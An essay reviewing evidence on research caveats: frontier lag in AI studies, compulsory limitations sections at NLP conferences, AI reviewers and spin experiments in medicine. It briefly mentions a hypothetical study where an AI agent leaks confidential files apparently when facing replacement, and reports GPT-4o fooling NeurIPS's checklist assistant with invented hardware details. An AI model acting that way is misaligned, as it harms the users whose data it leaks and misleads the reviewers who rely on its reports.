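Bowman had a handful of examples. Five years later, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured the delay across thousands of papers. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database of academic work and found 112,303 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that mentioned language models. A language model read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. Two people checked samples of its work.

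To measure capability, they used an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark results into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, the gap is

gap = score of the best model available to the public at the time of the test − score of the best model the paper tested

Across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated, the median gap between the best model tested and the best model available was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best available models gained roughly 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was about ten months of progress behind. The gap widened by about 4 points a year. About 17% of the papers had no gap, because they tested the best model available.

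The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test date. Most authors don't say when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication and then tried other values.

| Test date | Papers | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of publication, unless the paper gives a date | 12,671 | 14.84 |
| 180 days earlier, unless the paper gives a date | 12,668 | 10.45 |
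| 365 days earlier, unless the paper gives a date | 12,649 | 3.83 |
| Only papers that give a date | 746 | 3.52 |

The gap is positive in every row, but a reader who remembers only "10 points" is relying on a guess about dates. The gap is about a third as large among papers with known dates, although those papers may differ from the rest in other ways. For instance, authors in medicine give a date far more often than authors in coding.

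Readers usually can't work out the gap. Gringras and Salahshoor had the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those gave a test date. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, which affects their performance. Among papers that tested such models, 21.2% said in the full text whether this mode was on, and only 2.2% said so in the abstract. Of 3,052 papers, 36 reported every setting that applied to their model. Some papers named the model only as "ChatGPT", so Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess the version.

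Even so, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew a conclusion about AI in general rather than the model tested, and the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. The estimate depends on human judgement about what counts as general. It is 50.2% using one coder's labels alone and 58.6% using the other's.

The audit supports Bowman's account of the delay better than his account of its cause. He described pessimists relying on old failures, but papers with negative conclusions did not test models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The audit can't show that any conclusion was wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, because they did not repeat any of the tests with newer models. They also did not examine AI safety research as a field, so the lag there could be larger or smaller.

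A much smaller study, Iacono's *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), found a similar delay. In 40 hand-picked recent studies, the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, so much of the delay may come from journals. Seven of the 40 studies identified the exact model version they had tested.

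### Vague caution and precise caution

The natural reply to Bowman is that these authors needed more caveats. Iacono compares a result reported for GPT-4o, with the month of the test, to the same result written as "Large language models achieve 68%". Iacono points out that the first stays true, while the second may be false by the time anyone reads it. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that every paper state the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and what level of capability its authors claim to have tested, which they estimate would take about two sentences.

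An old or cheap model can also be the right one to test. A hospital that uses one needs to know how that model performs, and findings about whether patients trust an AI system may stay relevant longer than any performance score. The mistake is applying the result to newer models.

This reply works only if authors choose the right kind of caution. Suppose a second team puts an old, free model into the mock office. The model never works out how to attach a file, so it leaks nothing in 80 runs. The team reports that "AI agents do not appear to leak confidential files, though more research is needed". Despite its modest wording, this would falsely reassure a company about to install a model that can attach files. The team should have written that this model could not have leaked the file even if it had tried. *BAGELS* (2025), which introduces a collection of limitations from research papers,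 similarly criticizes hedging as safer for authors without making the research clearer or more useful.

If Bowman is right, people who read that "language models fail at diagnosis" will underestimate current models, but less often if they also see the version and date. If so, journalists and AI summaries will also tend to drop the version, and old failures will get repeated as current ones. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit can't settle either point, because they did not study readers or follow any finding from one paper to the next. If readers already discount old results, the missing dates do less harm than Bowman feared.

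## Does a requirement produce honest disclosure?

If limitations sections are a ritual, making them compulsory should produce more of them without making authors more candid. Natural language processing is a good field for testing this because EMNLP in 2022 and ACL in 2023 began rejecting papers that lacked the section. Thaeprasit and colleagues collected the 16,067 limitations sections in ACL and EMNLP papers from 2020 to 2025 and used a language model to sort their contents into categories. They looked only at this section of accepted papers, so their data show which limitations authors admit but not which ones they leave out.

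### How a language model sorted the admissions

One model split each section into short statements. Another, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled each statement from a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and examples. The codebook began with 18 kinds of limitation and 7 kinds of other content, such as plans for future work. "Scope Limitation", for example, covers statements that the authors tested only certain models, tasks, languages or datasets. When no category fitted, the model could propose a new one, and the researchers decided whether to add it, merge it with another or reject it. They worked in four rounds, one for 2020 to 2022 and one for each later year, and finished with 40 kinds of limitation and 10 kinds of other content.

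To check the model's labels, two or three of the researchers independently labelled the sections of 150 papers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.644 among the researchers and 0.647 with the model counted as an extra person, so the model differed from them about as much as they differed from one another. That is a modest standard, since Krippendorff treated about 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The researchers then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels. About 83% of the model's labels matched these, and the model found about 81% of the final labels.

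The researchers agreed well on what counted as future work (0.82) and fairly well on limited scope (0.64), but poorly on "Methodological Constraints" (0.34), a broad category for weaknesses in the approach. Trends in that category are therefore less reliable.

### What changed after the rule

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a limitations section | Under 10% | 97.8% at EMNLP 2022, 98.9% at ACL 2023, 100% at EMNLP 2025 |
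| Median length of the section | 142 to 191 words, depending on the conference | 138 to 150 words |
| Average number of kinds of limitation | 1.6 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Sections that admit limited scope | About 30% in 2020 | Over 65% in 2025 |

The rule clearly got authors to write the section. Conferences threatened automatic rejection but enforced the rule loosely at first. Of the 15,944 papers they accepted under it, 95 had no separate limitations section. Fifty of those discussed limitations elsewhere in the paper, and Thaeprasit and colleagues found no such discussion in the other 45. By EMNLP 2025, all 3,214 accepted papers complied.

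Compulsory sections are no longer than voluntary ones but cover more kinds of limitation, so each kind gets fewer words. Authors may now be listing flaws without explaining them, although they have enough room to explain. The file-leak researchers' careful paragraph, written with the *REAL ML* worksheet, covered four limitations and their consequences in 83 words.

The content of limitations sections has changed more than their length. Limited scope overtook methodological weaknesses as the most common admission at EMNLP 2022, the first conference with the rule. Among scope admissions, those about the size or type of model have grown fastest, from one section in 2020 to 1,097 sections, or 17.5%, in 2025. Typically, the authors tested one model and warn that their findings may not hold for larger ones. Admissions about language coverage have appeared in roughly 13% to 15% of sections since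 2022. One example from the study, "our models have not been examined on languages beyond English", closely resembles the remark that ACL's organisers had told authors was not enough.

Researchers can comfortably admit that a study's scope is limited, because every study has limits and stating them doesn't suggest a mistake. The file-leak researchers would lose little by writing that they tested one model, but much more by writing that they ran no trials without the replacement message. So if the ritual argument is right, we would expect scope admissions to grow, as they have.

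But the rule may not have caused that growth. Thaeprasit and colleagues warn that researchers were rapidly adopting large language models at about the same time. These researchers often can't afford to test the biggest models, so model size becomes an obvious limitation to mention. The share of sections that mention it also kept rising after the rule was in place, from 11% in 2022 to about 18% in 2024.

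The earlier sections also came from unusual authors. By the yearly counts, only 77 of the sections date from 2020 and about 260 from before the rule. A share of 30% among 77 papers has a 95% interval of about 21% to 41%, so chance can't explain a rise to 65%. But those 77 papers included a section voluntarily, when more than nine in ten others had none. Their authors may have had an unusual flaw to explain, while authors with only an ordinary boundary to report wrote nothing.

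The codebook also changed. The researchers added 22 of their 25 new categories in the first round, so the model had a much longer list when it labelled papers from 2023 onwards. A longer list makes it easier to find three kinds of limitation in a section, and narrower categories can take statements that would otherwise go under a broad one such as "Methodological Constraints". This can't explain why scope overtook that category at EMNLP 2022, which was in the first round, but it may have widened the gap later. A comparison with a conference that had no such rule in the same years would help to separate these causes.

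### Fields and companies

If authors were copying stock phrases, we would expect limitations to be much the same across fields. Thaeprasit and colleagues tested every combination of 29 research areas and 40 kinds of limitation, and only 32 of the 1,160 differed significantly from the average across all fields, which they describe as homogeneity. However, they used a strict correction for running so many tests, and many kinds of limitation are rare, so they could easily have missed real differences. The differences they did find make sense, which suggests that at least some authors are describing their own work. Papers on efficient models reported sensitivity to training settings 3.5 times as often as expected, and papers on summarisation reported relying on automatic scores 3.3 times as often.

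The researchers compared papers whose affiliations were all large companies with papers that had no large-company affiliation, leaving out mixed teams. The two groups differed significantly on only one of the 40 kinds of limitation, even though companies might have more reason to keep quiet. Limited scope appeared as a limitation in 56.6% of the company papers and 63.6% of the others. Company papers were slightly more likely to mention poor results (9.0% against 6.9%) and slow methods (11.9% against 8.8%), though these gaps could be due to chance.

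The scope gap may have an innocent explanation, since large companies can afford to test more and bigger models. The gap is weaker evidence of reticence than the medical survey by ter Riet and colleagues, in which industry-supported studies acknowledged fewer limitations overall. The comparison is also of little use for judging leading AI developers, because it identified large companies from the Forbes Global 2000, a ranking of publicly traded firms. OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held when the 2025 list came out, so their papers would have counted among the others.

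### Soft landings and preemptive buffers

Authors can also soften an admission by what they put next to it. Thaeprasit and colleagues found two such patterns. In a "soft landing", the authors follow a limitation with future work or with a reason why they couldn't avoid it. In a "preemptive buffer", they mention strong results just before the limitation. A short section for the file-leak study could contain both:

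> **Limitations.** Our scoring program agreed with human readers on all 80 transcripts. But we tested only one model in one simulated office, and our findings may not generalise to larger models.

Statements about future work are common in these sections, so they will often follow a limitation by chance. To estimate how often, the researchers shuffled the order of the statements within each paper 2,000 times and counted what ended up next to a limitation.

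| What authors wrote | Where | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future work | Just after a limitation | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| A justification | Just after a limitation | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Steps already taken to reduce the problem | Just after a limitation | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Strong results | Just before a limitation | 17.5% | 11.8% |

These percentages are shares of the non-limitation statements that come directly after a limitation, or directly before one, not shares of papers. So when authors followed a limitation with something other than another limitation, that statement was about future work 40.2% of the time.

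The soft landing is statistically clear but small. About 40 of every 100 such statements are future work, against 33 expected by chance. The preemptive buffer is more telling because it works in only one direction. Strong results come before a limitation more often than chance predicts, but after one much less often (4.5% against 11.8%). They are especially common just before an admission that the method performed poorly, preceding 23.3% of such admissions against 9.1% expected by chance.

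Neither pattern proves that authors are trying to manage the reader's impression. Thaeprasit and colleagues point out that the order of statements alone can't establish intent, or even that two neighbouring statements are about the same thing. For example, "Our method works well on short texts but fails on long ones" counts as strong results followed by poor performance, but it is also a clear way to say where the method works.

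Softening does more harm when it replaces the admission. In 2025, 90 sections (1.4%) contained no statement that the model labelled as a limitation. In some of them, the authors described testing further cases as future work without saying that they had left those cases out. Faizullah, Urlana and Mishra (2024) also found that many authors presented future plans as limitations when they themselves read 60 papers from *LimGen*, their dataset of 4,068 ACL, EMNLP and EACL papers with limitations sections.

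The reading by Faizullah and colleagues also gives some support to the defenders of the section. They judged the stated limitations fully relevant to the paper in 37 cases, partly relevant in 20 and irrelevant in 3. They also judged that a reader could have worked out the limitations from the rest of the paper in 12 cases, could have partly done so in 35 and could not have done so in 13. The section therefore gave readers new information in roughly a fifth of the sample. These proportions are rough, because the sample was only sixty papers and the researchers chose them for variety.

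### Do authors admit what reviewers find?

One way to look for limitations that authors leave out is to compare the ones they state with the weaknesses their reviewers raise. *BAGELS* began this comparison with 12,671 papers from NeurIPS and ACL, 1,000 from the biology and medicine journal PeerJ, and public reviews for 2,802 of the NeurIPS papers. A language model extracted an average of 8 limitations from each paper and 10 from its reviews.

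We can't tell from those averages how many of the reviewers' 10 limitations were already among the authors' 8. In the follow-up, Al Azher and colleagues counted 6 or 7 limitations per paper from authors and 10 to 12 from reviewers, then had a model merge the two lists and remove duplicates. The merged lists held 51,300 limitations for 2,700 papers, or 19 per paper. That equals the sum of the highest counts, 7 and 12, so the model apparently removed hardly any, which suggests that authors and reviewers mostly raise different points. But the model may have kept near-duplicates, or the researchers may already have removed duplicates from the reviewers' count.

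Even if reviews and limitations sections had no points in common, that wouldn't prove that authors were hiding things, because reviewers see the limitations section before they write and have little reason to repeat it. Faizullah and colleagues argue that the two are complementary, because authors know the study firsthand while reviewers may concentrate on whether it suits the conference.

Ye, Pang and colleagues found in *Are We There Yet?* (2024) that reviews written by language models matched the authors' stated limitations 4.5 times as closely as human reviews did. Human reviewers evidently do more than repeat what the authors say. Authors therefore have a reason to choose carefully which limitations they admit, because a language model's review of the file-leak paper may repeat "we tested one model" without mentioning the missing comparison runs.

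*BAGELS* also tests how predictable stated limitations are. It removed the limitations sections from ACL papers and asked language models to write limitations from the remaining text. On average, GPT-3.5's list covered about 77% of the limitations in the removed sections. If an old and fairly weak model can predict that much, much of what these sections contain can't be surprising to readers.

The 77% in *BAGELS* seems to conflict with the 13 papers in *LimGen* whose limitations readers couldn't have deduced, but the two tests set different standards. *BAGELS* counted a guess as a match if another model judged it similar in content or topic, so "the study used few datasets" could match a precise account of which dataset was biased and how. The 77% therefore measures how often authors admit to familiar kinds of problem, and their accounts could still include useful details.

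### The NeurIPS checklist assistant

Some authors leave out a limitation because they haven't noticed it. To help with this, NeurIPS offered authors an AI assistant in 2024 that checked their answers to the paper checklist. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

Authors volunteered through a blog post that NeurIPS published eight days before the abstract deadline. For each of the 15 checklist questions, GPT-4 received the paper, the authors' answer and their justification, then looked for discrepancies and suggested improvements. It marked each answer as fine or in need of improvement. Only the authors saw the feedback, so it couldn't count against them in review. They made 234 submissions to the assistant, some of them repeat versions of the same paper.

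The assistant gave every submission at least 8 "needs improvement" marks out of 15, and more than half received 12 or more. Even so, about 70% of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using it found it useful, and 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. Their usefulness ratings and their enthusiasm were both lower than they had expected. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness.

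The changes that authors described were mostly to the checklist. Thirty-five gave details of what they would do:

| Planned change | Authors |
|---|---|
| Improve the justifications in the checklist | 14 |
| Add details about experiments, datasets or computing | 6 |
| Correct a wrong checklist answer | 2 |
| Improve the discussion of limitations | 2 or fewer |

Forty papers went through the assistant at least twice, so Goldberg and colleagues could see what authors changed. In 39 of them, the authors rewrote at least one justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Longer justifications can be better, and these authors were trying to comply, but the comparison covered only the checklists, so it can't establish that the papers became more candid. The trial also had no control group, and people who volunteer for extra checking a week before a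 deadline are probably more careful than most.

The researchers also tested whether authors could fool the assistant. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications using the assistant's feedback, without changing the paper. After three attempts, scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. In the examples NeurIPS (2024) gave, the model invented a description of the hardware and gave a placeholder web address for the code, and the assistant accepted both. NeurIPS concluded that the assistant might help authors but would be a poor substitute for human review.

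Its value for disclosure is therefore limited. An assistant that compares a justification with the paper can detect that the file-leak researchers answered "yes" to the limitations question without having a limitations section. To detect that they ran no comparison trials, it has to judge the experiment itself. Current models are far better than GPT-4 and could probably do this, but authors would still decide whether to publish what the assistant found.

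### Do reviewers punish candour?

Little is known about whether reviewers follow the instruction not to penalise honesty, which ACL also gave its reviewers in 2023. The best-known evidence is that researchers told Smith and colleagues they feared rejection. That fear explains why authors disclose less, but it doesn't show that reviewers would have penalised them for disclosing more.

No one appears to have tested how human reviewers judge the same paper with and without its admitted limitations. Comparing the acceptance rates of candid and less candid papers wouldn't show whether candor affects acceptance, because papers with more flaws have more to admit and also deserve lower scores.

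Thaeprasit and colleagues have data that bear indirectly on this. ACL accepts some papers for its main conference and others for Findings, a companion publication for work that the organisers judged sound but didn't select for the main programme. If reviewers punished particular admissions, those admissions should be more common in Findings, but none of the 39 kinds of limitation differed significantly by type of publication. Limited scope appears in 63.2% of long main-conference papers and 61.4% of Findings papers, and poor results in 7.5% of both. However, this comparison leaves out rejected papers, where a serious penalty would show up, and ignores how damaging each admission was.

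The only direct experiment used AI reviewers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) took 21 public papers and deleted the passages that stated limitations or negative results. For comparison, Guo made another version of each paper with the same amount of background text removed. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed both versions and estimated where each would rank among all submissions, from 0 to 100.

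With their limitations removed, the papers ranked about 1.1 points lower with the GPT models and 1.4 points lower with Claude, but both differences were small enough to be chance. According to the confidence intervals, stating limitations could have lowered a paper's ranking by at most 0.8 points. Claude models from Opus 5 onwards listed honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 50% to 67% of their reviews, against 18% for Opus 4.6.

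If admitting a flaw didn't hurt a paper, as with these AI reviewers, authors would gain nothing by keeping quiet. But Guo could delete only limitations that authors had chosen to state. If they had already left out the most damaging ones, the experiment measured only the effect of the less harmful ones. An experimenter would have to add a serious admission to a paper to measure how much it hurts.

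Guo has some evidence that some kinds of limitation count against a paper more than others. Across 678 reviews, the AI models mentioned limited scope more often when they favoured accepting a paper than when they favoured rejecting it, by 6 to 27 percentage points depending on the model. They mentioned problems with how a method had been evaluated more often when they favoured rejection, by 13 to 20 points. So AI reviewers seem to regard limited scope, the admission that has grown most in language processing, as minor. The missing trials in the file-leak study are an evaluation problem, which AI reviewers seem to treat as more serious.

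These results may not apply to human reviewers, or even to later models. Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% of 183 randomly chosen submissions, while Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 10%, so how Claude responds to candour could also change between versions. AI reviewing still matters in practice, because some reviewers use language models even after agreeing not to. Guo cites a survey at the 2026 ICML conference in which 22.5% of reviewers who had made that agreement said they had used one anyway.

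### How the ritual argument fares

The ritual argument goes too far in claiming that compulsory limitations sections are useless. Authors now name more kinds of limitation than those who wrote the sections voluntarily. Most of the sections in the *LimGen* sample were relevant to their papers, and some gave readers information they couldn't have found elsewhere. A reader deciding whether to use a method on Turkish text, or with a larger model, will often find a warning where there used to be none.

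There is better evidence, though all of it is indirect, that authors learn which limitations are safe to admit. Admissions about scope have grown most, a weak model can predict most of what authors admit, and authors tend to place good news before bad. Each of these findings could have another explanation, but at least one very likely reflects caution about reviewers. The requirement most likely produces admissions that are true and relevant but mild.

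Nobody has measured how often authors disclose their most damaging flaw, which is the outcome the argument depends on. Researchers could take papers whose reviewers agreed on one serious weakness and check whether the submitted version disclosed it. They could then compare conferences that require a limitations section with conferences that only ask a checklist question, over the same years. They would need to include rejected papers and use the submitted versions, since authors often add a limitation after a reviewer points it out. *BAGELS* found public reviews for NeurIPS papers but none for ACL papers, so a fair comparison would probably need conference organisers to share their records.

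## Do caveats change what readers believe?

Naming a study's worst flaw in a limitations section is useful only if readers take the flaw into account. Conference organisers assume they do, but researchers have rarely checked. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review of research on slanted reporting in medicine, covered 35 reports, only two of which looked at how the slant affected readers. Most of the experiments below come from medicine or from news about official statistics, so applying them to readers of AI papers takes some guesswork.

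### A limitations section in the abstract

The abstract is the most-read part of a medical article after the title. In the guideline *PRISMA for Abstracts*, Beller, Glasziou and colleagues (2013) advised anyone writing a systematic review, which gathers and assesses all the studies on a question, to briefly summarize the evidence's strengths and limitations in the abstract. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, tested whether including the limitations affects readers.

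Researchers took 30 published abstracts whose conclusions favoured a treatment and made two versions of each. One had a limitations section, typically 27 words long, just before the conclusion. The other had none, and the researchers deleted the limitations that nine of the original abstracts had mentioned. In an abstract on urinary tract cancer, they added that the trials were small and methodologically weak, that none was blinded, and that two had closed early. They left in place the conclusion that the treatment "significantly increases the likelihood" of a response.

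In one experiment, researchers emailed 4,807 clinical trial authors and recruited 300 clinicians. Each clinician read one abstract, randomly assigned to include a limitations section or not, and answered five questions on a scale of 0 to 10. The clinicians didn't know what the experiment was testing.

| Question | Without the section | With the section | Drop with the section (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
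| Confidence in the results | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.7) |
| Confidence that the conclusion is valid | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.07 (−0.5 to 0.6) |
| Confidence that the treatment could benefit patients | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.7) |
| Confidence that the results could influence their practice | 3.8 | 3.8 | −0.08 (−0.6 to 0.5) |
| Whether the authors conducted the review rigorously | 4.1 | 4.4 | −0.4 (−1.0 to 0.2) |

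The first row was the main outcome. All five differences are small enough to be chance.

Yavchitz and colleagues planned their trial to have a 90% chance of detecting a one-point drop in confidence, which required 266 people. The interval for the main outcome extends only to a drop of 0.7 points, so a one-point drop is unlikely. But if the limitations section lowered confidence by half a point, a trial of this size would detect it only about 40% of the time.

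The choice of readers also limits what we can learn from the result. More than half of the clinicians had written a systematic review, and 59% had training in clinical epidemiology, so they probably expect small, unblinded trials whether or not the abstract mentions them. Similarly, an AI safety researcher who reads that an agent leaked a file in a simulated office may suspect that nobody ran the comparison trials, while a government adviser might not.

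The clinicians also had little confidence to lose, because even without a limitations section they rated their confidence in the results below the middle of the scale. The researchers had replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "intervention A" and removed the names of the authors and journal. This stopped the clinicians from relying on what they already thought of a drug, but may also have made them warier than usual. People who read about a well-known AI company's latest model, by contrast, already have opinions about the company and the model.

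The result could mean that the clinicians ignored the caveat, so it was useless, or that they had already allowed for the limitation, so they didn't need the caveat but it might still help people with less training. Yavchitz and colleagues favoured the second explanation and recommended repeating the trial with less expert readers. They also noted that they had written the caveats neutrally and left the conclusions unchanged.

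### Changing the conclusion

A companion trial published the same year did change the conclusions. Boutron, who also worked on the limitations trial, led this study of 300 clinicians and 30 abstracts of cancer trials. In every trial the treatment had failed to show a statistically significant benefit on the main measure, but the abstract made it look better than that, which medical researchers call spin. Boutron's team rewrote each abstract without the spin and kept it within 25 words of its original length.

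*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one original text alongside its rewritten version. The original conclusion described a breast cancer treatment as "at least as effective" as its comparator, with results slightly in its favour, and recommended it as an additional option. The rewritten conclusion was that the treatment "was not more effective". The rewritten version also included figures missing from the original, such as the number of deaths in each group.

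Clinicians who read the spun abstracts rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 out of 10, while those who read the rewritten versions rated it at 2.9, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The interval for the 0.71 difference runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect could be almost nothing or more than a point. Readers of the spun versions also rated the trials as less rigorous, at 4.5 against 5.1. Perhaps they noticed something wrong with the abstract but still thought better of the treatment.

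The gap between detecting spin and resisting it is clearer in language models. Yun and colleagues gave the 60 abstracts to 22 models, and the spin raised the models' ratings of benefit by an average of 3.38 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate at judging whether an abstract contained spin, at 97%, but it was still more easily swayed than the clinicians. Current models are much stronger than these, so the size of the effect may be out of date.

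The effect was larger on patients than on clinicians. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 patients and caregivers from an online community and had each read one news story about a drug. They chose stories about widely shared research and, where several covered the same study, used the most heavily spun. For the comparison versions, they rewrote every headline, removed exaggerated language and added cautions.

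| What the researchers changed | Readers | Drop in rated benefit, 0 to 10 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Added a limitations section to an abstract and left the conclusion alone | 300 clinicians | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.7) |
| Removed spin from a cancer abstract | 300 clinicians | 0.7 (0.07 to 1.35) |
| Removed spin from news of animal or laboratory research, and added cautions | 300 patients and caregivers | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
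| Removed spin from news of early trials without randomisation, and added cautions | 300 patients and caregivers | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Removed spin from news of late-stage randomised trials, and added cautions | 300 patients and caregivers | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

The table is weak evidence that authors should narrow a claim instead of adding a caveat. One of the two clinician trials found a statistically significant effect and the other didn't, but the difference between them could be due to chance. It is about 0.6 points, with an interval from roughly −0.2 to 1.5.

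The abstracts differed too. Boutron's team selected abstracts that misrepresented a failed result, so rewriting them corrected a definite error. The abstracts in the limitations trial favoured treatments that may well have worked, and a caveat about small samples shouldn't make a reader abandon a conclusion that is probably right. A fair comparison would test both changes on the same abstracts.

The news trials can't separate the effect of new headlines from that of new cautions either, because every rewritten story had both. They do suggest that a strong caution has a limited effect. For animal and laboratory research, the standard caution was that fewer than 1% of drugs tested at that stage gain approval for patients. When asked how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, readers of the rewritten stories still gave an average answer of 5.8 out of 10. They may not have read the scale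 as a probability, but 5.8 is hard to reconcile with a figure below 1%.

### When the wording matters most

Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *The influence of the statistical significance of results and spin*, varied the wording and the result separately. They invented a trial of two back-pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil, in which Naranex did better by 1.31 points. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.04) in half of the abstracts and just short of significance (p = 0.06) in the rest. Half of the abstracts in each group contained spin. The 297 health students and professionals who finished the study rated how strongly they agreed that Naranex was better.

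Spin made readers favour Naranex when the result had narrowly missed significance, but it made no apparent difference when the result was significant and readers favoured Naranex anyway. The wording of a claim therefore seems to have most influence when the results are ambiguous. The file-leak data don't establish why the leaks happened, so a phrase such as "when facing replacement" could badly mislead readers about the cause.

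Small changes in wording can also alter how broadly people read a finding. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 lay and expert readers, along with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, single-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion was in the present tense ("statins reduce"), in the past tense ("statins reduced"), or hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Readers rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was, on five-point scales.

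| Form, compared with the plain present tense | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.36 lower | 0.05 higher |
| Hedged | 0.30 lower | 0.14 lower |

Readers interpreted claims in the past tense more narrowly but found them no less credible, which supports changing "leak" to "leaked" in the rewritten file-leak headline. Hedging also led readers to interpret claims more narrowly, but it made the claims less credible. One reader objected to a conclusion containing "might", saying it "doesn't need any study at all to say that". Tense may affect the public less, though. The past tense led psychologists and biomedical researchers to narrow their interpretations more than lay people did, and an earlier study of lay readers found no difference between the two tenses.

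Better wording also depends on authors or editors to supply it. Shinohara, Suganuma and colleagues (2017), in *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry*, judged that 20 of 60 trial reports overclaimed in the abstract's conclusion. Some authors admitted that a result wasn't significant, or called for replication, and still promoted the treatment. Editors may struggle to prevent this. *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce 'spin' in biomedical literature* describes a randomised trial in which an editorial intervention had no significant effect on spin in abstract conclusions.

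### Telling the public that a number is uncertain

Scientists and journalists often worry that admitting doubt will reduce the public's trust in them, but whether it does seems to depend on how they express the doubt. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others saw a sentence warning that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

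| What people read | Perceived uncertainty of the number | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a vague warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

People understood from the range that the number was uncertain, but they trusted the number about as much as before and the writers just as much. The vague warning lowered trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. When van der Bles and colleagues repeated the experiment, the vague warning again lowered trust in the number but had no significant effect on trust in the writers.

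*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but didn't affect trust in its source. A warning that the number was uncertain, without a range, lowered trust in both.

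These findings are reassuring for the reputation of anyone who states an interval, but less so for readers' judgement. A rate that could be from 10% to 34% is a much less reliable basis for planning hospital beds than an exact 17%. Yet in van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, neither halving or doubling the range nor changing the warning from "slightly" to "a lot" higher or lower significantly changed how uncertain people thought the number was. People responded to being told there was doubt, but hardly to how much doubt there was. If the same is true of limitations sections, a reader may give "we tested one wording of the message" and "we ran no trials without the message" about equal weight.

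Several of the topics were politically contested. People's views on them affected how much they trusted the figures, but not how they responded to the uncertainty. This matters for AI, where people hold strong opinions about whether the technology works and whether it is dangerous.

The file-leak researchers could therefore report their interval and probably lose little trust. But they can't give a range for the missing comparison, so they must describe that problem in words. Kerr and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a number from doubts about the evidence behind it, which communicators usually express as a list of caveats. They tested only the first, so the limitations trial is still the closest test of the caveats researchers most need to convey.

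### Does admitting doubt make authors more persuasive?

Ezra Klein worried that a modest note above a forceful argument would make readers trust the author and then believe everything. The part about trust has experimental support. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two studies with 702 participants, in which people trusted researchers more, and thought them more credible, when the researchers criticised their own work and planned to reform it. In the second study, the difference came mostly from the researchers who offered no self-criticism, which suggests that readers penalised a lack of self-criticism more than they rewarded self-criticism.

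In the experiments on numbers, however, stating a range did not change trust in the source, and a vague warning sometimes lowered it. These averages may hide differences between readers. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in earlier studies, ranges signalled honesty and competence to 25–49% of people, and dishonesty and incompetence to 8–20%, so Klein may be right about a sizeable minority of readers.

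No experiment here found that a caveat makes readers believe a claim more firmly, which his full worry also requires. In the limitations trial, clinicians' belief in the treatment barely changed, and the upper end of the interval was a rise of 0.4 points. But a weaker version of the worry fits the evidence quite well. The clinicians rated the reviews with a limitations section about 0.4 points more rigorous and believed their conclusions just as much, though the difference in rigour could easily be chance. If the difference is real, admitting flaws earned the authors a little respect without weakening belief in their conclusions, which is also what sceptics mean when they call caveats a form of cover.

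None of these researchers tested Klein's example, a probability stated above a long argument. Because a probability is a number, it may affect readers more like a range than like a vague warning. Unlike a range, though, "60% confident" mostly describes the author's confidence, not how far a figure could move.

### An experiment with readers of AI research

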